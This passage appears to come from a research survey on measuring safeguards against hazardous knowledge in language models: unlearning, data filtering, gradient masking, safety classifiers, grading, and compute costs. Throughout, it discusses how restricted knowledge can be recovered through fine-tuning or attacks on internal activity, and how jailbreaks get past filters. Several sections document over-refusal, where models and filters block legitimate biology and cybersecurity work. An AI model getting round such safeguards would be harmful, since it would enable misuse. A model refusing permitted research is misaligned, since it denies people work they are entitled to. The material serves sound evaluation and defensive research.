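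Unlearning can leave the same gap between formats. In 24 experiments with RMU on geography facts, Proud and Fram edited two Qwen models at different depths. In the eight runs with the deepest edits, the share of questions on which the model ranked the true completion first fell to between 47% and 60%, yet yes/no questions still identified the true answer every time. (None of the 24 edited models would have been fit for release anyway, because all of them did more collateral damage than the experimenters allowed.)

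Proud and Fram's experiment on film directors is harder to interpret. After they removed the refusals from five defended models, those models wrote the right director's name for 0% to 46% of the test questions, while undefended models did so for 57% to 61%. The defended models still ranked the right director first among four candidates in 94% to 99% of cases. But the two scores come from different sets of questions, and Proud and Fram had selected attacks that kept the ranking score at 90% or more, which partly explains the high ranking scores.

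### Programs that have to run

Recognizing an answer is much less useful when the task is to make something that works. Proud and Fram tested the model's Perl by having it write programs and running each one against a set of checks. They used 33 problems, with four attempts at each, and the model originally solved 93.9%. During one RMU run that edited all 36 layers of the model, performance declined slowly at first. Then the share of working programs fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between training steps 367 and 373.

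Part of the reason may be that a program works only if every piece is right. If a program has 100 pieces and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, about 37% of its programs will work, but at 98% only about 13% will. A small further loss of skill can therefore look like a collapse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in pilot runs the models with edits to several layers often gave truncated or empty replies. The sharp drop also comes from a single run, which does not show how often such drops happen.

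Running the code is a very good way to grade success, but it is much less informative about failure, since an empty reply and a program with one misplaced bracket both score zero. Proud and Fram caution that a loss of working programs does not prove that the skill is gone. When they edited only one layer, the failed programs still looked like Perl, and in all five runs that met their limits on side effects, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

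The probability that the model assigns to a correct program written by someone else is easier to measure, because no code has to run, and it changes smoothly during training. But it is a poor guide to whether the model can still write working programs. Proud and Fram compared unlearning methods around the point where this probability had fallen by the same set amount. By then RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal activity toward random noise, had destroyed 76% to 93% of the original performance. NPO, which trains the model to assign lower probability to forbidden answers, had destroyed only 8% to 15%. The calculations differed in some details between methods, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Judged by the probabilities alone, the two restrictions would have seemed about equally strong. The noise-prediction error in *SOPHON* is a similar measure, and it may be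 an equally poor guide to the quality of the faces that a model can create.

### Questions that give away their answers

Multiple-choice scores can also be too high. Always picking the longest answer beats guessing on WMDP's biology questions, and a model may be able to eliminate implausible options. O'Brien and colleagues rebuilt the biology part of WMDP to deal with this problem, because they wanted to test whether their filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject.

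O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four options for each WMDP question, but not the question itself. The models picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. Training on leaked questions cannot easily explain the result, since the best model's training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out. Removing the 405 questions left a shortcut-free version with 868.

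They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. The model is given a question without the options, and the testers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as its choice. The model doesn't write an answer, so this is still a classification task with a chance level of 25%. The version leaves out 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

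The table shows how the unfiltered and filtered models did on each version.

| Version of the biology test | Questions | No filter | Weaker filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Only the guessable questions | 405 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| Shortcut-free | 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| Fill-in | 1,076 | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

The model with the strictest filter scores 15 points above chance on the original test, 10 points above chance on the shortcut-free version and at chance on the fill-in version. A developer could truthfully report any of these results. But the unfiltered model's score also falls from version to version, so a more informative measure is the share of its above-chance score that the filtered model keeps. That share is about 54% on the original test and about 53% on the shortcut-free version, so removing the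 guessable questions made the test harder but barely changed the estimate of how much knowledge this filter had removed. The change was larger for the weaker filter, where the share fell from 58% to 49%.

The second row of the table suggests why. The strictest filter lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 points, but filtering out biology should hardly have affected them if they tested only exam technique. Some of these questions probably test knowledge, because a person who knows biology can often pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The shortcut-free version is therefore not a pure measure of knowledge, and the discarded questions do not test only exam technique.

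The filter might also have lowered the scores by removing many multiple-choice questions from the training data, which would have left the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, none of which contained terms from the filter's word list. Both improved by about two points on the shortcut-free version, so the gap between them remained.

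The test version can change which restriction looks best. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice but slightly worse on the fill-in version. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activity were surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but did not work on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks gave the models a general way to do well on multiple-choice questions.

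### The same exam score, different written answers

None of these versions shows what a model writes when it has to answer in its own words. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) asked for such answers to WMDP's biology questions from twelve models, each a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with a different unlearning method. A separate language model judged whether the correct answer followed from each reply. The original, unedited model passed on 70% of the questions.

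On the multiple-choice version, the models edited with NPO and RMU scored nearly the same, at 28% and 27%. But the NPO model's written answers passed for only 2% of the questions, compared with 16% for the RMU model. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four option letters together, and that the strings the model was most likely to write were nonsense. In one example, it answered a biology question by repeating the same username. It also scored 46% on the general exam MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model. At least part of the NPO model's low written score therefore reflects trouble writing anything coherent, rather than lost knowledge of biology.

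Methods that teach a model to decline forbidden questions generally did worse than the others on multiple choice, because the edited models still picked too many right answers. Their results on written answers varied widely. A model edited with a method called ELM answered 38% of the questions correctly, while one edited with IDK+AP, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, answered only 7% correctly. A developer who tested IDK+AP only on written answers would overestimate how well it worked, for much the same reason that Proud and Fram saw 159 refusals from models that could still identify most of the capitals.

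### Grading what a model writes

Code is easy to grade because a computer can run it. Someone has to read most other written answers, but a large test produces too many for people to read every time. The first automatic graders looked for phrases such as "sorry" and treated any reply without one as a success for the attacker. This fails when a model apologizes and then does what the user asked.

A more careful approach is to write a separate checklist, or rubric, for every prompt. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) does this for 500 public prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The prompts concern weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Knight and colleagues hold another 510 prompts private to keep them out of training data. They left out cyberattacks, partly because they found it hard to set an objective risk threshold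 that an automatic grader could apply.

Experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions for each prompt, about details that would give an attacker practical help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. Three language models, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer each question about a reply, and the majority decides. The reply's score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the tested model's risk score, from 0 to 100, is the average over all prompts. Every prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, to catch models that earn a low risk score by refusing everything.

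Among the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested, all released between May 2024 and April 2025, risk scores ranged from 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 for DeepSeek-R1. Because these scores are averages, they hide some important differences. A model that gives a fully harmful answer to one prompt in five and refuses the rest scores 20. So does a model that reveals one detail out of five in every reply, although the first model is probably far more useful to an attacker. The percentage also gives every question on a checklist equal weight, even though a single missing step could make the rest of the answer useless.

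Knight and colleagues compared the panel's grades with those of human graders, and the two agreed 89% of the time, or 88% for weapons of mass destruction and explosives. Humans confirmed 92% of the panel's "yes" answers, and the panel caught 94% of the cases where humans had answered "yes". Using three models instead of one hardly helped, since the panel scored 92.98 on these two measures combined and o3 alone scored 92.90. Deciding whether a model had refused a harmless request was easier, and a single small model did it with 95% accuracy.

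The 89% agreement between the panel and the human graders depends on which replies they graded. If these figures all describe the same set of grades, they imply that the humans answered "yes" about 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "yes" would have agreed with them that often. The figures also imply that the panel said "yes" to more than a quarter of the questions that humans answered "no". The high share of "yes" answers is not surprising, because the human grades date from when the testers were looking for prompts that worked. A well-restricted model would give mostly harmless replies. Plain refusals are easy to grade, but evasive or partly garbled replies may not be, and the published agreement is weak evidence of how well the panel would grade those.

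Fan and colleagues compared three automatic graders with one another but not with people. Two were models built to judge whether one statement follows from another, and the third was a small general-purpose chatbot. The original model scored 70%, 72% and 62% under the three graders, and the ELM-edited model scored 38%, 40% and 31%. The graders mostly agreed about which methods leaked more, so the ranking seems fairly reliable. The percentages are less reliable, since changing the grader moved some of them by as much as ten points. Agreement among the graders also does not show that they are right, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, because all three could be making the same mistakes.

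The hardest replies to grade are confident, detailed and well organized but contain an error that would ruin any attempt to follow them. A checklist question about whether a reply contains a certain kind of detail may get a "yes" for an invented one. Knight and colleagues criticize earlier tests for counting fictional locations and useless instructions as successful attacks. Their own questions are more specific, but they acknowledge that the people who wrote the prompts and interpreted the replies were experts in attacking AI models and lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers. A panel that agrees with these people could therefore still miss errors in the chemistry.

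Some restrictions are designed to make a model give fluent, wrong answers. Proud and Fram's geography models had learned to name a believable wrong city once their refusals were gone. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model they had trained on biology documents with errors that would look plausible to people outside the field. A grader who cannot spot the errors would report that such a restriction had failed, even though the attacker received false information. Conversely, a tester who knows that a model gives decoy answers and dismisses everything it writes as wrong could miss a correct answer.

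Comparing each reply with a known right answer, as Fan and colleagues did, solves the problem for short factual questions. It works less well for a long plan, which can be right in ways the answer key does not cover or wrong in one step out of twenty. A tester needs specialists in the subject to grade at least a sample of these plans. The sample should come from the restricted model, because a grader that does well on an ordinary model's answers may not have been tested on decoys or half-garbled text.

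## Damage to permitted uses

A restriction can pass every test in the restricted domain and still make the model worse for people doing legitimate work. Researchers usually check for this with MMLU, a general exam on which Zephyr-7B lost only one point after RMU. But the three subjects closest to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity (college biology, virology and computer security) make up only 410 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, or about 3%. If a model went from answering 82 of the 100 computer security questions correctly to answering 32, its overall score would fall by less than 0.4 points with every question weighted equally, and most developers would dismiss that as noise.

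*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve unlearning methods and published scores for these subjects. The table shows five of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. ATU barely changed this model, so the ATU row shows roughly what the original model scored.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
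|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8% | 44.1% | 66.1% | 77% | 53% | 82% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 25.9% | 64.3% | 74% | 49% | 58% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 27.6% | 63.1% | 76% | 54% | 58% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 27.3% | 60.9% | 76% | 51% | 48% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 71% | 31% | 32% |

RMU lowered the overall score by about two points and the computer security score by 24. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of the same method, left the model not much better than guessing in virology and computer security, yet it still scored 60% on MMLU. (With only 100 computer security questions, a gap of a few points between two methods may be luck. A gap of 24 is not.)

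### Forbidden, adjacent and general material

Ataee and Triantafillou divide the test material into three categories to show this damage. Forbidden material is what the developer wants the model to lose. Adjacent material comes from the same field, but the model should keep it. General material is unrelated to the field. For WMDP, they use hazardous biology and cybersecurity text as forbidden material, ordinary bioscience and programming text as adjacent, and Wikipedia articles as general.

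The adjacent set is the hardest to choose. It must not depend on knowledge the developer wants to remove, because losing that knowledge is the intended effect, not damage. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that no measurement of the model can settle where this boundary lies, so a person has to decide. The original model must also do well on the adjacent set, because otherwise there is no performance to lose. The set must also be close to the forbidden material, which Ataee and Triantafillou checked with a standard program that scores how similar two texts are. The average score was 0.101 between forbidden and adjacent text, and 0.008 between adjacent and general text.

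The same split is useful for data filtering, because a filter that drops a whole document also drops its harmless passages. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens partly for this reason.

### The adjacency gap

Exam scores show what a model gets wrong after unlearning, but not how widely the method disturbed it. For that, Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of its weights. For a weight θᵢ and a collection of texts C, the sensitivity is

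> Fᵢ(C) = the average, over all texts x in C, of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²

where L(x) is the model's error in predicting text x. A large value means that a small change to the weight would change the error a lot. They calculated these values before and after unlearning, and expressed the size of the difference as a percentage of the size of the original values. This percentage is the shift for that collection. The adjacency gap is the shift on forbidden material minus the shift on adjacent material, so a positive gap means that the method changed the model more where it was supposed to.

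They then sorted the results into four classes:

- **No-op:** every shift is below 1.5%, so the method did almost nothing.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters as large as the bigger of the other two shifts.
- **Partially localized:** the general text is mostly unaffected, and the forbidden material shifted more than the adjacent material.
- **Collateral dominant:** the general text is mostly unaffected, but the adjacent material shifted at least as much as the forbidden material.

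| Method | Forbidden | Adjacent | General | Adjacency gap | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.00 | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | +1.01 | Partially localized |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | −0.19 | Collateral dominant |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | −10.22 | Collateral dominant |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | −2.69 | Globally destructive |

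These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. For every point of shift on forbidden material, RMU produced 0.86 points of shift on adjacent material, which it should have left alone, and Adaptive-RMU produced 1.03. A tester who compared only forbidden with general material would miss this. The forbidden shift is 29 times the general one for RMU and 13 times for Adaptive-RMU, which makes both methods look precise.

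RMU was the only one of the twelve methods classed as partially localized on this model, but its lead over Adaptive-RMU is uncertain. The 95% margins on the two adjacent figures are about 1.2 and 1.1 points, larger than either gap. Both figures also average biology with cybersecurity. On biology alone, RMU's gap was −0.05 and Adaptive-RMU's was +0.15, which would swap their classes, although a separate robustness check gave RMU a biology gap of +0.85. The exam scores are better evidence that Adaptive-RMU does more damage.

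The same method can fall into different classes on different models. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localized on two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. Results also depend on the benchmark. Ataee and Triantafillou also ran TOFU, which uses fictitious people, and MUSE, which tests whether a model can forget particular news articles and books. On the MUSE books, NPO shifted Llama-3.1-8B by 13.29% on the forbidden text and 0.03% on adjacent text, but on WMDP it shifted the adjacent material twice as much as the forbidden material. The model had learned the book passages in recent fine-tuning, whereas hazardous biology is spread throughout its original training. A clean result on TOFU or MUSE is therefore poor evidence that a method will remove virology without damaging related knowledge.

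A large shift in an internal measure shows that the model's sensitivity changed, but not whether knowledge is gone, suppressed or stored differently, or whether users will notice. DPO had the largest shift on adjacent material in the table, yet its accuracy on a small set of adjacent questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Across the twelve methods, the adjacency gap had essentially no correlation (−0.13) with the equivalent gap in exam accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the internal measure may pick up changes with no immediate consequence, or that the exams may miss real damage. Until this is resolved, a tester who finds a bad adjacency gap should run more adjacent questions and rely on those results to judge the damage.

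Some of the adjacent knowledge was probably suppressed rather than erased. When Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned the RMU model on 50 forbidden documents, its WMDP cybersecurity score rose from 25.9% to 44.1%, and its score on a small set of adjacent security questions rose from 50% to 75%. Both scores returned to about their levels before unlearning. An honest user who repairs the adjacent damage may therefore remove the restriction too.

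### Refusals of legitimate requests

A model that keeps all its knowledge of ordinary biology is still no help to a biologist if it refuses to answer. Researchers call this over-refusal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, measures both over-refusal and the refusals that developers want. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand and reviewed them in three rounds.

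| Tier | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse everyone, apart from vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

The refuse score is the share of the 398 catastrophe and dual-use prompts that a model refuses, and the permit score is the share of the 144 related-biology prompts that it answers. The permit prompts serve the same purpose as the harmless counterparts in *FORTRESS*. A panel of three small language models decides whether each reply contains what the user asked for, and a vague reply counts as a refusal. The panel does not check accuracy, so a confident wrong answer still counts as an answer.

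Among 52 models, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most permit scores were above 98%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 76.3%. Ten of the 24 related-biology themes were deliberately chosen to be close to dangerous subjects, and most of the wrongful refusals were on those themes, so the 76.3% score does not mean the model would refuse a quarter of a working biologist's questions.

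The refuse score also needs careful reading, because it counts refusals of dual-use prompts as correct, although Marshall and colleagues want verified researchers to get answers to them. A model that refused every catastrophe prompt and answered every dual-use prompt would suit those researchers perfectly and score 62.6%. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's refuse score as 64.6%, but that total doesn't show whether Beam refuses mainly the catastrophe prompts or fails to refuse about a third of the prompts in each tier. *Beam Model Technical Report* also cautions that a high refusal rate doesn't reflect the harm of refusing legitimate biology requests. Developers should publish a separate score for each tier.

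Refusals also change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the permit score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 37.3% on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5, which means it answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts. Its refuse score on dangerous prompts stayed near 99%. The change came from blocks outside the model, which suggests a new setting in the safety filter. The extra refusals in October may still have provided some protection that BioTIER cannot detect, because it includes no jailbreaks or long conversations. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% over roughly a month. Scores in a launch report can be out of date within weeks, so they should include the date of the test.

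Over-refusal looks much more common when an AI agent has to carry out a whole research task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could reason about it.

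The likely cause is vocabulary, since the routine tasks mention pathogens and toxins openly while the hazardous tasks avoid such words. That contrast is part of the design, so the result does not show that filters refuse more honest users than dishonest ones in general. The routine tasks are also not perfectly safe, because Wintermute and colleagues chose work that journals had been willing to publish but that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse.

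### Detection and false alarms

A safety filter's detection rate is the share of dangerous requests it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. Many filters produce a danger score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter flags a request. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little without the other.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports detection and false-alarm rates for six openly available filters, tested on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal. Llama Guard 4 had the best detection rate, flagging 76% of the hazardous tasks, but it also flagged 55% of the routine ones. Nemotron flagged only 12% of the routine tasks but caught 9% of the hazardous ones. Shieldstral gave the routine tasks higher danger scores on average than the hazardous ones,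 so no threshold could make it useful here. Several filters flagged work on malaria control and an Ebola diagnostic test, apparently because of the disease names.

appliedscientific's leaderboard for *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, combines the two rates by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Llama Guard 4 would score 0.21 and Nemotron −0.03. This is a fair summary of how well a filter distinguishes misuse from permitted use, but it doesn't account for how rare misuse is.

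Suppose a company receives a million biology requests in a month, of which 100 are attempts at misuse. Its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Misuse | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999,900** | **1,000,000** |

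Of the 10,094 flagged requests, 95 are misuse. That is 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. In general, if p is the share of requests that are misuse, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

> dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Better detection hardly helps, because even a perfect detection rate would add only five more correct flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of correct flags to about 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,500. A test with 40 or 144 routine tasks is too small to measure a rate that low. Developers would need to test many thousands of ordinary requests to judge filters meant for everyday traffic, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

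Nobody knows the real value of p. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic was not sure that any of the people behind them meant harm. One effort can involve many requests, and the count leaves out whatever Anthropic missed. Still, the count suggests that p is very small.

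The harm a false alarm does depends on what the flag triggers. Flagging 10,000 of a million requests is a modest burden if each flag only sends the request to a slower, more careful check. If a flag ends the conversation, the burden falls heavily on a few people, because false alarms cluster around certain subjects. Agents are affected most, because a single task can involve many requests. An agent that makes 100 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one.

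### How much loss is acceptable

Wintermute and colleagues conclude from the spread in refusal rates that developers have no consensus on how much research value to trade for safety. People who want fewer refusals point to the work that refusals interrupt. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about a laboratory method for clinical samples. Four open-weight models answered it, and a molecular biologist graded the best answers at 85%, above the 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question graded by one person, but it shows how easily a blocked researcher can use another model.

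The evidence from cybersecurity is broader. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a competition. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall, 43.8% for requests about hardening a system and 0% for requests about reading logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Saying that the work was authorized also made refusal more likely. When the researchers removed such statements from requests that had been refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model should not simply believe such a statement, since an attacker can type it too, but there is no good reason to treat it as a warning sign. Campbell argues that refusals slow defenders while attackers face no equivalent constraint, but the data include no attackers and so cannot establish the second half of that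 claim.

The best argument for looser restrictions is that strict refusals may add very little security. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* acknowledges that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 catastrophe and dual-use prompts, though BioTIER does not measure whether those answers were correct or useful. But SecureBio wants permissive developers to become stricter, rather than strict ones to relax.

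Defenders of strict refusals argue that misuse could cause far greater losses than false alarms do. Suppose each false alarm from the invented filter above wastes $50 of a researcher's time, or about $500,000 a month in total. If a deliberate pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the filter is worthwhile as long as it lowers the monthly chance of one by more than one in two million. Someone who accepts this calculation will tolerate many false alarms. The calculation fails if people planning misuse switch to another model, or if refusals delay vaccines and treatments, since each false alarm could then cost far more than $50. The dispute depends on whether refusals mainly prevent misuse or mainly impede research, which *RefusalBench* treats as an open question.

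Strict developers also have a reason not to exempt scientists as a group. The people in Anthropic's five published case studies were working scientists who, according to McPhillips, had bypassed regional controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked them voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. If so, there is no public safeguard to fall back on when a company relaxes its filter.

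Some of the loss is unnecessary on either view. Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless prompts with almost no change in its refuse score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July while its permit score changed by no more than about two points. The remaining loss is mostly in dual-use research, which Marshall and colleagues would open to verified users with institutional oversight. They admit that researchers can share credentials and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intent. The arrangement also requires the developer to control access, so it does not work for open-weight models, whose developers have to choose one level of restriction for all users, including virologists.

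## Compute: what a restriction costs to build, to run and to undo

Restrictions require compute, the arithmetic that chips do to train and run a model, and remove some of the model's useful abilities. Researchers measure three different amounts of compute and often call any of them "overhead".

- **Building cost** is the extra compute that goes into making the restricted model, divided by the compute for training the same model without the restriction. The developer pays it once.
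- **Running cost** is the extra compute for each answer, divided by the compute the model itself uses to write that answer. The developer pays it for as long as people use the model.
- **Recovery cost** is what an attacker spends to get the ability back. It means most when divided by the cost of training a new model to the same level, but many papers give only a number of training steps or tokens.

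Two approximations help convert between these figures. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running the trained model takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes.

### The cost of building

Data filtering requires the developer to check hundreds of billions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the compute needed by working in two stages. A simple word search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier then checked the rest to identify those that were really about the restricted subject. The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and the whole job took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

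The strictest filter skipped the classifier, so it needed even less compute, but it removed more text, a loss that compute figures don't measure. In the last phase of training, it removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% for the version with the classifier.

The classifier's share of compute also depends on the size of the model. Checking a given body of text takes the same amount of compute whatever model is trained on it, but training a larger model takes more. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the classifier's share would fall to about 0.08%. But a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to train a new one on filtered data, which would take about 100% of the original training compute.

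Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label individual tokens instead of documents. In the version that worked best, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. They say only that the classifier takes a small fraction of training compute. It consists of two small models, one reading forwards and one backwards. If each has 224 million weights, labelling a token takes about 8% as much compute as training their largest model on it, not counting the compute used to train the classifier. For a model with 100 billion weights, the share would be about 0.15%. Developers probably can't save much compute by filtering only the later part of the data, because the filter became far less effective the later Rathi and Radford switched it on.

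Filters also make mistakes, and the model learns from any forbidden text they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested selective gradient masking, a method that is less affected by these mistakes. The method reserves a small part of each layer for the restricted subject. Text labelled as forbidden changes only the reserved weights. Some of the permitted text trains the rest of the model to work with the reserved weights switched off, and all other text trains the whole model as usual. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

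Much of what the model learns from unlabelled forbidden text also ends up in the reserved weights. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

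To estimate the method's cost, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. They also trained ordinary models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

> ℓ = αC^(−β)

Here ℓ is the model's error in predicting text, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants estimated separately for each group of subjects. The curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the restricted one. The compute penalty is the share of the original compute that the ordinary model would not have needed.

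| Method | General knowledge | Subjects related to biology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

The restriction is meant to produce a high penalty on biology, but a high penalty in any other column is damage. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the developer used the compute saved on biology to train on more general text. Gradient masking has a 5% penalty on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper), which means that an ordinary model could have reached the same error with 5% less compute. This figure cannot meaningfully be added to the 0.83% in O'Brien and colleagues' work, which measures the operations that the classifier carried out.

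Gradient masking may be worth the extra compute when labels are poor or when a developer wants two versions of a model. Before the developer zeroes the reserved weights, the model still has its knowledge of the restricted subject, so a single training run could supply one version for vetted users and another for everyone else. The standard settings don't work well for this, because even the unrestricted version had an 85% penalty on biology. Looser settings reduced that penalty to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty after zeroing the weights to 88%. All the models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues call the results a proof of concept.

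### The cost of running

Unlike data filtering and gradient masking, safety filters add to the compute needed for each answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) placed two filters around a model, one to check the request and one to check the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The system added 23.7% to the compute for answering and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

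Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a successor to the 2025 system that refuses 0.05% of real traffic. It uses 40 times less compute than an intermediate design they tried, which needed more compute than the 2025 system.

That intermediate design, the exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers seem safe on their own. It used 50% more compute than the previous generation because a larger model had to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage version, in which a classifier that needs less compute reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one.

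In the final system, a linear probe replaces the classifier that used less compute. The probe calculates a weighted sum of internal activity that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion weights. In production, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

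The table gives their figures for all four systems. Compute is relative to the previous generation, and the last column is calculated from it.

| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of real traffic | How many times cheaper the final system is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 29 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 43 |
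| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 8 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | – |

Cunningham and colleagues could accurately have reported an 8-fold, a 29-fold or a 43-fold saving in compute. The 29-fold figure is the most useful to someone replacing the previous system. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of that system's compute, not of the compute used to answer. If the previous system added 23.7% to the compute used to answer, as the 2025 version did, the final system adds about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the filters in the table were guarding different models.

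The paper also compares a combination of probe and classifier with the classifier alone. On recorded attacks, the combination did better with a hundredth of the compute. But the final system sends 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so it should reduce compute only about 18-fold compared with running that classifier on all traffic. Some of the savings also came from newer models and general engineering. The two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but its updated second-stage classifier alone used three times less.

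The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. The final design's rate of 0.05% is almost eight times lower than 0.38%, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% of the previous-generation system in the table. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

These savings would matter little if the filter that uses less compute were easier to get around. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The final system did best by this measure, but testers found only one serious jailbreak against it and five against the two-stage version, so the difference between those two rates may be due to chance.

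### The cost of undoing

In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of text and its weights change slightly. The total number of tokens is the number of steps times the batch size in tokens, and the compute is about 6N times that total. Some papers count examples instead, but an example can be anything from a one-line question to a long document, and an attacker can use the same one many times.

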